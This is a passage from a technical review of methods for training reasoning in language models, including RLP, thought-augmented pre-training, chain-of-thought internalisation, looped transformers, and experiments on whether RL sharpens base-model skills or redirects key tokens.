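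At NVIDIA, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, developed this idea into a training objective for the last phase of pre-training. At a chosen position in a document, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the text before that position and writes several thoughts, 16 in the standard setup.
2. For each thought, the trainer records the log-probability that the model gives to the real next token after reading both the text and the thought.
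3. A reference copy, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the model's own, scores the same token without any thought.
4. The reward is the log-probability with the thought minus the log-probability without it.
5. Training makes a thought more likely if its reward is above the average for its group, and less likely if it is below.

The reward for a thought $c$ is therefore

$$r(c) = \ln p_\theta(x \mid \text{text}, c) - \ln \bar{p}_\phi(x \mid \text{text})$$

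where $x$ is the real next token, $p_\theta$ the model and $\bar{p}_\phi$ the reference copy.

Suppose the text reads "Barack's wife was born in" and the reference copy gives "1964" a probability of 0.2. If the model writes the thought "his wife is Michelle" and then gives "1964" a probability of 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats. A thought that names the wrong woman and lowers the probability to 0.1 gets a reward of −0.69. If these are the only two thoughts in the group, the average reward is 0.11, so training pushes the model towards the thought about Michelle. Because the rewards are graded, the group provides a training signal even if "1964" never becomes the model's top guess, whereas an RLVR group in which every attempt fails provides none.

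RLP updates the model only through the tokens of the thoughts and omits the ordinary next-token loss. This phase therefore trains the model to write thoughts that make 1964 more likely, but doesn't directly train it to predict 1964.

Reinforcement Pre-Training, published earlier in 2025 by Dong and colleagues, has the model reason before predicting a token and rewards it only if the prediction matches the text, according to Hatamizadeh and colleagues. A thought that raised the right token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 would earn nothing if the model then chose a different token. The method also uses a small helper model to select hard-to-predict tokens, whereas RLP can in principle use every position.

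### What the thoughts cost and what they buy

RLP can generate up to 32,768 tokens to predict one token, since it uses sixteen thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore applied it to a single random token in each document. Even so, processing 170 million tokens of text took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, after further training on a reasoning dataset.

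| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.2% |
| Ordinary, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Ordinary, same compute | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

RLP beat ordinary training by more than five points at equal compute. It also worked on plain web pages, where it reached 42.1%. RLP scored 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7% at equal compute, but RLP's own developers ran the comparison.

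Shorter thoughts use less compute, but limiting them to 64 tokens lowered the average score to 11.5%, far below that of the unmodified base model. Doubling the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens barely raised the score.

The largest test of RLP against ordinary training used NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which has 12 billion parameters. Hatamizadeh and colleagues took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, gave it 250 million tokens of RLP, and compared it with the same checkpoint after another 200 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training. The RLP model scored 61.3% on average and the ordinary one 42.8%. After both went through the usual imitation of worked answers and RLVR, they scored 68.1% and 65.3%, and the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

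Before that later training, the ordinary model scored 25.25% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, which is no better than guessing. It had probably not yet learned to reason its way to an answer in the format of the test. If so, later training teaches most of what RLP taught, and the lasting benefit is the 2.8 points. That benefit is uneven, since the ordinary model finished ahead on the science tests, 66.9% to 64.8%, when the researchers averaged several sampled answers instead of taking the most likely one. Qwen3-14B-Base, a slightly larger model, rose from 60.7% to 65.0% after RLP on a billion tokens.

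### Writing the missing thoughts into the text

A developer can also add the thoughts to the training text in advance and train with the ordinary loss. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried to reconstruct the thinking that led an author to write a passage. They contrast this with Ruan and colleagues (2025), who mainly added background knowledge that a text leaves unstated.

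Ishibashi and colleagues took 150,000 short passages about science and mathematics and another 150,000 from American court opinions. They had Gemma2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, write a thought of up to 512 tokens for each passage, including remarks such as "Hmm" and "let me double-check". They then put each thought in front of its passage and trained the base version of the same model on the combined text.

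On MMLU, the base model scored 65.8%. Training on the science passages alone raised this to 67.3%, and adding the thoughts raised it to 69.1%. Training on the court opinions gave 66.7% without thoughts and 68.1% with them. Thoughts about law helped even on science and mathematics questions, raising the score from 66.2% with the opinions alone to 68.3%.

The thoughts more than doubled the training text for the science passages, from 36.8 million to 85.8 million tokens. The models trained with thoughts still did better at the same number of training tokens, but that comparison doesn't include the compute used to generate the thoughts. The test prompts also contained examples in the same thought format, which may have favoured models that had seen it in training.

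A weakness of this method is that the chat model wrote the thought with the passage already in its input. In one example, the thought ends with a decision to call a proof trivial, and the passage then describes the proof as immediate. A model trained on such text learns to imitate thoughts written with the outcome in view. In RLP, the model sees only the earlier text, so a thought earns a reward only if it is useful.

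### Teaching with steps and then removing them

Training on written steps can also teach a model to answer without them. The stepwise method of Deng and colleagues (2024) first trains a model to write full chains of thought, then gradually removes the chain from the beginning as training continues. For 6+2−3+4, the model would first learn to write "8, 5, 9", then "5, 9" and finally just "9". Researchers call this internalisation. The Mistral model that Yu probed had this kind of training.

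The method works on multiplication of large numbers, where ordinary fine-tuning on the answers fails. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reverse-engineered an internalised model to find out why. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends only on the last digit of each number, but the fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digits, plus whatever carries over from the columns to its right. The internalised model had learned to combine all of these. According to the paper, the standard training recipe doesn't encourage a model to learn such long-range dependencies.

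*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. It points out that long multiplication needs only local operations if the digit products are laid out in a grid, and it reports that a network with 321 parameters is then enough. On this view, the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a line. That may be right about multiplication, but a language model reads its input as a line of tokens, so it still has to handle those dependencies. Some large models now do, as the tests by Baherwani and colleagues showed, so the failure of ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reflect a fixed limit of transformers.

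### Why answers alone give so little guidance

Parity problems show most clearly why the intermediate steps help. Suppose a model sees a string of 30 bits and must predict whether the number of ones at 16 secret positions is odd or even. A model that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. The loss therefore stays at chance level until the model has found all 16, and there are about 145 million possible sets.

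*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley and Princeton, breaks the problem into a tree. The written chain first gives the parity of eight pairs of secret bits, then combines these results into four, two and finally one. A model learning one of the first eight steps has to find the right pair among only 435. The researchers then replace the written steps with zeros, one level of the tree at a time, so a problem with 16 secret bits takes four training stages instead of 15.

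A simplified transformer trained this way provably learns to compute the parity in one forward pass, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the input length. Without the intermediate steps, no training method of this general kind can do better than chance with so few examples. In an experiment, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with all the steps removed, and each layer handled one level of the tree.

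The match between layers and levels is partly built in. Huang and colleagues set gates by hand so that each layer updated only one level, and they let each position attend only to lower levels. They also rounded the weights to whole numbers after every update. Their proof shows that removing steps gradually can work when the architecture already reflects the structure of the problem, but it does not guarantee that this will work in an ordinary language model.

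### What the model learns in place of the steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, gave transformers more freedom. Many of their tasks were counters, in which the model adds a series of numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 7, a counter that starts at 3 and reads 5, 6 and 2 moves through the states 1, 0 and 2. The models had to give the final state after 15 to 25 inputs.

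Training on the full chains succeeded, as did many of the runs in which the researchers then removed the steps, but training on final answers alone failed. The internalised models didn't need a layer for each step, since even one-layer models sometimes succeeded. With the number of parameters held fixed, making a model wider helped more than making it deeper. The networks had learned to process many inputs in parallel. Unlike the steps in Huang and colleagues' model, theirs had apparently not moved up into successive layers.

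These parallel methods were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers changed the test data so that the inputs tended to have a different total, the internalised models did much worse than those that wrote their steps. This may be because a model that adds everything up before finding the remainder gets little practice with unusual totals. If 25 inputs are drawn evenly from 0 to 6, about 95% of their totals lie between 55 and 95, whereas a model that works step by step never handles a sum above 12. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a small part of the network has to learn the remainder operation for many inputs at once.

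They also found that counters to 11 and 13 were harder to internalise than those to 14, 15 and 16. They suggest that a network can split 14 into counters to 2 and 7 and run the two separately, which is impossible for a prime. This explanation fits 14 and 15 but not 16, which can't be split this way.

Developers may not need to remove the steps in a strict order. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on chains of every length, mixed together, each with a hint about how long the answer should be. The same model could then learn to answer directly or write out the full chain. That would avoid one drawback of internalisation, the loss of written steps that a person could check.

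### Thoughts that stay as vectors

Coconut (Hao and colleagues, 2024), short for "chain of continuous thought", is a compromise between writing steps and removing them. An ordinary model reduces its last hidden state to one token and feeds that token back in at the bottom layer. Coconut feeds back the hidden state itself, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then writes its answer in words. Each round runs the model through all its layers again, as a written token would, and a hidden state can hold more information than a single token.

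*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on grade-school mathematics, using GPT-2 and a training set of 385,000 problems. The written chains contained only calculations and averaged fewer than 30 tokens.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Tokens and vectors generated |
|---|---|---|
| After written steps | 42.7% | 27.6 |
| Directly, after training on answers alone | 19.1% | 2.2 |
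| Directly, after stepwise removal | 30.1% | 2.2 |
| After continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 36.6% | 12.2 |
| After continuous thoughts with supervised steps (SIM-CoT) | 44.8% | 12.2 |

Stepwise removal recovered just under half the accuracy a model loses by answering directly. Coconut recovered more but was unstable. Increasing the number of thought vectors from four to five cut its accuracy to 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical. They still held numbers but had mostly lost the operations, such as whether to add or subtract them.

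Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of guidance about what each vector should contain. SIM-CoT therefore adds a second network during training, which learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector. With this addition, training stayed stable with 8 or 16 vectors. The second network is removed after training, so answering takes no extra computation, but researchers can still use it to translate the vectors into words and inspect them.

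With this extra supervision, GPT-2 did slightly better than with written steps and generated less than half as many tokens. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, SIM-CoT raised the score of CODI, a related method, by three points, but Wei and colleagues claim only that it matched written steps. All these chains are very short, so we can't tell from them whether a few vectors could replace the thousands of tokens that reasoning models write.

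### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. Running four layers twice takes as much sequential computation as running eight ordinary layers once, but there are half as many layer weights to store.

Looping should remove the need for a second copy of a fact in the upper layers. If the model identifies Michelle on its first pass through the layers, it can retrieve her birth year on the next pass from where it was first stored.

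*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a dataset of the same size and design as Wang and colleagues' invented world. An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to combine the facts left out of the two-hop training questions, however long it trained. A four-layer model that looped through its layers twice, using the same compute per forward pass, learned to do so after about 7,000 passes over the training data. A model with four loops took about 2,000 passes and less time overall.

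The looped models first memorised their training data, then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations, and only much later combined the facts that training had kept apart. Both kinds of model found the right bridge entity for those facts, but only the looped models could complete the next lookup. This is good evidence for the two-copy account, because sharing the weights removed the failure attributed to separate weights.

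### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Looping did much worse in a stricter test. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two groups of 500 entities, with no facts linking the groups. The model was trained on two-hop questions about the first group, but only on atomic facts about the second. With two loops, it correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group and 8.3% of those about the second.

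The model had found the right bridge entity in nearly every case, since the logit lens gave it a probability of about 1 after the first loop. But the hidden state that held the entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the input embedding of the same name. The layers had learned to look up facts from input embeddings, and on the second loop they received this hidden state instead.

To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues changed the hidden state between the loops, without any further training. They mixed it with the input vector of the entity that it most strongly suggested:

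$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, e_{\text{top}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $e_{\text{top}}$ is the (normalised) input vector. When $\alpha$ was 0.1, accuracy on the unfamiliar group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it came close to 100%. The model had therefore stored all the facts it needed in a usable place, and it failed because the bridge entity reached the second loop in the wrong form.

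Plain looping can probably do better than the 8.3% suggests. Fu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples for 3,000 passes, or 60 million examples in all. Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model went through about 37 times as many before it generalised. Its training data also had 7.2 inferred facts for each atomic fact available for composition, compared with 2 in Fu and colleagues' data. Longer training on more inferred facts might have brought the two forms of the name together.

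DiscoLoop builds the correction into the network. After each loop, it converts the hidden state into probabilities for every token, averages the tokens' input vectors weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state. With the same amount of training, it reached nearly 100% on both groups, and about 95% on the unfamiliar group when the facts were English sentences.

This repair resembles a chain of thought. A model that writes "Michelle" also turns its hidden state into a name and feeds the name back in at the bottom layer. DiscoLoop does this inside the forward pass while keeping the original hidden state. Part of the advantage of written steps may therefore come from putting an intermediate result into a form that the layers can already use.

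### Longer chains and larger models

Looped models can also learn much longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained them on questions with gradually more hops, using 15,000 questions for each length and a small graph of 200 entities and 10 relations. The models needed more than 1.3 million training steps to reach four hops, but by then they had learned a general procedure they could reapply, and each additional hop up to 19 took fewer than 8,000 steps. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary transformers needed about ten times as much data for each additional hop, although their graph was larger and had more relations.

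One model trained with eight loops learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, and it could answer some with as many as 24 when it ran more loops at test time. But too many loops made its answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking, so the model needs a rule for when to stop. A rule from earlier work stops when another loop barely changes the prediction. This often stopped too soon, and Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the model to be confident.

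Two projects from 2025, Huginn (Geiping and colleagues) and Ouro (Zhu and colleagues), applied looping to language models trained on real text. Fu and colleagues used Ouro's design to train three 440-million-parameter models, each with four loops, on 20 billion tokens. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard tests, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. The gain is small, and because the comparison includes only looped models, it doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer with the same compute would have done better.

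Every loop adds computation for every token, including easy ones such as "in", unless the model can stop early. Sharing weights also leaves the model less capacity to store facts. According to Kohli and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) trained looped and ordinary models of the same effective depth on 250 billion tokens. The looped models showed a stronger tendency towards reasoning but memorised less and predicted text less well.

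### What this means for stored knowledge

The results from RLP and the added thoughts are little evidence for or against Su's claim that implicit reasoning governs how well a model organises knowledge, because the researchers measured test scores rather than how the models store facts. These methods could even make compact storage less likely if developers used them throughout pre-training. Once a thought contains Michelle's name, the model can predict 1964 without learning to combine the two facts internally. This is speculation, and researchers have so far applied RLP only at the end of pre-training.

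Internalisation is harder to reconcile with the strong form of Su's claim. Two copies of the same network can end up answering the same task directly but compute the answer differently because one first learned from written steps. So direct prediction alone doesn't determine what a model learns to do in its layers. However, this evidence comes from arithmetic and counters, while Su's claim is mainly about facts.

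The looped models support a narrower version of the claim. They learn from the same kind of data and still answer directly, but they can use one stored copy of a fact at either hop. This suggests that storage was fragmented in Wang and colleagues' experiments because each layer had its own weights, not because the reasoning was implicit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that, on familiar combinations, a model follows the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and that prolonged training brings memorised facts into that path. If so, a looped model has an advantage because each fact needs to enter the path only once. A developer correcting Michelle's birth year in such a model should also need to change only one copy, although this is a prediction from the architecture and not yet a result.

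## First account: reinforcement learning selects what pre-training supplied

Developers of reasoning models mostly left pre-training and the network architecture unchanged, and used RLVR to get long chains of thought. One explanation is that the base model already had the necessary skills, such as splitting a problem into cases, checking a total or starting again, and that reinforcement learning made it use the right ones more often and at better moments. Yu Su's hypothesis is a version of this explanation.

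This explanation has two versions that make different predictions. In the sharpening version, reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole solutions that the base model already found likely. Sampling from the base model more cleverly should then work about as well as training it. In the decision-point version, reinforcement learning mainly changes what the model writes at a few points where the solution could continue in different ways, such as whether to accept a total or check it. Changing a few tokens should then be enough, because the base model can write the rest.

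### Problems the base model already solves sometimes

If reinforcement learning only selects from what pre-training supplied, the base model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model when it gets enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. It compared each with a GRPO-trained version on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, and sampled between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem.

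The RL-trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an RL-trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead also lost its lead. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, though those experiments mostly started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

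The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training. These are its scores on held-out olympiad-style problems:

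| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the benefit and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage at 256 attempts by 4.4 points. The paper's claim that base models consistently do better is a little too strong, since three of the six algorithms it compares left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's. But none raised it by as much as one point, while all of them more than doubled pass@1.

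A correct answer after hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them.

Their remaining argument is that the base model already assigns high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that the RL-trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical ones. However, they used only two problems, and a response can have low perplexity even if it contains dozens of tokens that the base model would rarely choose. For example, if a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If 40 of those tokens instead had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity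 would rise only to 1.21.

Both versions of the account predict what Yue and colleagues found about coverage, so researchers have to intervene on the base model to tell the two versions apart.

### Sampling whole solutions by their probability

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the effect of reinforcement learning without any training. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to a complete response $x$, they sample instead from the power distribution

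$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$. Raising every probability to the fourth power makes likely responses much more likely relative to the rest. If one response is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes sixteen times as probable. This helps only if the responses that the base model finds likelier also tend to be right, a premise that Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) spell out in a later paper on the same method.

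Lowering a language model's temperature has a similar effect, but it sharpens the choice of each token separately, which can give quite different results. Suppose that opening A leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.4, while opening B leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the openings are weighted by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are 0.4⁴ and three times 0.2⁴, so A is picked 84% of the time. The power distribution therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

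Nobody can compute $p_\alpha$ directly, because the sum runs over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there on.
3. The sampler compares the two versions. It tends to keep the one with the higher probability under $p_\alpha$, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose it.
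4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

On typical problems, this generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing one response. MATH-500 in the table is a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
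| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The best evidence for the sharpening version comes from power sampling, which recovered about 86% of GRPO's gains on MATH-500 for the two Qwen models. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every k above 1.

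However, lowering the temperature alone recovered more than half of the gain for both Qwen models. The largest advantages over GRPO come from Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO barely helped on mathematics and made programming worse, so they provide little evidence about how sharpening compares with reinforcement learning that works. None of these models wrote a long chain of thought. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens before sharpening, 679 after sharpening, and 671 after GRPO.

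### Sharpening on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test on problems where reinforcement learning did lengthen the reasoning. They trained their main model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO without first having it imitate worked solutions. During training, the median attempt grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. They then gave the base and trained models the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised average single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

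The table compares power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

| Test and model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
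| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling still helped on MATH-500, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it did no better overall than greedy decoding, which uses far less compute.

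Karan and Du's results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues partly because the baselines differ. Karan and Du's base scores come from sampling at full temperature, while Zhang and colleagues had already lowered it. If we measure from Karan and Du's low-temperature scores instead, power sampling recovers 60% to 70% of the remaining gain on MATH-500. That is still well above what Zhang and colleagues found, so the models or the quality of the training must matter too.

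A defender of sharpening can blame the sampler. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at scattered clusters of uncertain tokens, so a sampler that rewrites from random positions wastes most of its computation. This problem should be worse for long responses. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192, so each block could be 512 tokens long instead of 192. When they restricted the rewrites to positions where a classifier predicted a large difference between the base and RL-trained models, accuracy stayed at 9.8%. This partly answers the objection, though a better sampler might still improve accuracy.

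A perfect sampler could also have trouble. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a model has repeated a line a few times, it usually assigns a high probability to repeating it again, and sharpening favors high-probability text. The most likely response is often correct on easy problems, but there is less reason to expect this on AIME problems, which the 4-billion-parameter base model gets wrong nine times in ten.

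### Steering a base model at chosen moments

The decision-point version needs a different test, in which the base model does most of the writing and something else makes the important choices. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built such a hybrid for nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning behaviour. To find the categories, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few recurring features. For each category, they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the base model's hidden state to make the model show that behaviour.

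When the hybrid writes a solution, both models predict each token. If they agree, it uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads off which category the reasoning model is in, and the base model continues with the matching vector added. Here are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Its training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
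|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. For the RL-trained models, Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. When they picked the category at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs they tested.

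They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. Yue and colleagues saw a similar contrast. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both got.

The paper's title goes further than the evidence, though. The reasoning model supplies the timing, but some of the "how" may have come from it too, because the researchers trained the steering vectors to reproduce the tokens it wrote where the two models disagreed. Fifteen vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems, which limits how much they could have carried over. But the small models and the grade-school problems raise the 76% average, and for the two larger models on competition problems, roughly half the gap remained. Low recovery after imitation could also mean that the vectors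 were a poor fit for those models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler hybrid with no vectors to train. At each position, they compared the base model's most probable token with the RL-trained model's. Where the two matched, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they differed, the hybrid used the RL-trained model's token. Either way, both models then continued from the same text.

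The hybrid scored 18.44% on the 120 AIME problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Only about 4% of its tokens came from the RL-trained model. On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three pairs of models, while power sampling recovered 18% to 27%. Meng and colleagues (2026) had already found something similar with a different rule for borrowing tokens.

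These few tokens also made the responses longer. The base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL-trained model's averaged 6,504. The hybrid's averaged 6,217, even though the base model wrote 96% of the text.

AIME 2025 Problem 4 shows how one word can do this. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a certain equation. The solutions form two families of 51 and 67 pairs, and (0, 0) belongs to both. The base model never found the answer in 16 attempts. In one of the hybrid's responses, the text had reached 51 + 67 = 118. The base model's most likely continuation was a new section, while the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The hybrid then checked whether the two families overlapped, with the base model writing most of the check, found (0, 0), and gave the correct answer of 117.

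### The first word and the later ones

Every hybrid response on these problems began with "Alright", because the RL-trained model starts its responses that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how much of the gain came from this word alone, and whether simple rules could replace the later borrowing.

| What they did to the base model | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
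| Nothing | 10.00% | 0% |
| Made it begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Made it begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Borrowed the RL-trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Forced "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.48% | below 0% |

A single word recovers a third of the gain, and Sophie Wang and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, trace such cues to the training data. The exact figure is uncertain, because adding the word "I" halved the effect and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The evidence for the later tokens is stronger. They added 5.2 points beyond the gain from the opening, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

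Most of the later tokens don't look like reasoning moves. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 75% were ordinary changes of wording. Words that open or interrupt, such as "Alright" and "Wait", and the prefix "Re-" (as in "Re-examining") together made up less than 3%.

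The RL-trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but every rule that forced reflective words into the text lowered accuracy. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Pausing evidently helps only where there is something to check.

### What the borrowed tokens carry

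The hybrid's success counts against the sharpening version. If reinforcement learning mainly favoured whole solutions that were already likely under the base model, power sampling should have recovered a good part of the gain on AIME. It recovered almost none, while replacing a small share of tokens recovered nearly all of it. At those positions, the base model's most likely token was by definition different from the replacement, so reinforcement learning had changed which tokens ranked highest, beyond making the likeliest ones likelier. The test doesn't rule this version out, because the reservations about the sampler still apply and sharpening whole solutions can also reverse the ranking of two tokens, as in the example of openings A and B.

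It is harder to judge how far the result supports the decision-point version, because the important tokens, roughly 250 per response, came from the trained model. If reinforcement learning had taught that model a new skill that it needed only at the turning points of a solution, the hybrid would have gained that skill through the tokens, and the experiment would have had the same result. Zhang and colleagues write that their findings do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

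In one row of the table, responses began with "Alright" and used the base model's top choice at the disputed positions. Accuracy reached 14.74%, which recovered about half the gain, even though every token after the first word was the base model's own. The RL-trained model was still needed to identify the disputed positions, but the base model's uncertainty might have identified them nearly as well. A classifier given only the base model's confidence and the position in the text could pick out the places where training had changed the predictions most. Given one such place and one ordinary place, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. The base model is therefore typically uncertain at the points where reinforcement learning changes its predictions, but fails to make the right choice there.

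That complicates the idea that reinforcement learning teaches "when", because replacing a new heading with "Wait" is as much a decision about what to write as about timing. It would help to know how much probability the base model gave to each borrowed token. Selection is a fair description of what training did if "Wait" was a close second to the new heading, but a less fair one if the base model would have written it once in ten thousand tries.

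The hybrid also casts doubt on one reading of the results from Yue and colleagues. With Qwen3-4B, the base model had caught up with the RL-trained model by 256 attempts, solving 61.6% of problems to its 61.4%, but the hybrid solved 67.5%. Giving 92% of the attempts to the RL-trained model and the rest to the base model solved only 61.5%, so the hybrid's advantage came from mixing the two within a response. The RL-trained model's choices can therefore widen the range of problems solved, although its own attempts are too similar to show this. Its 16 responses to a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain than its lead over the RL-trained model, because the confidence interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero.

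### When a reward favours thinking

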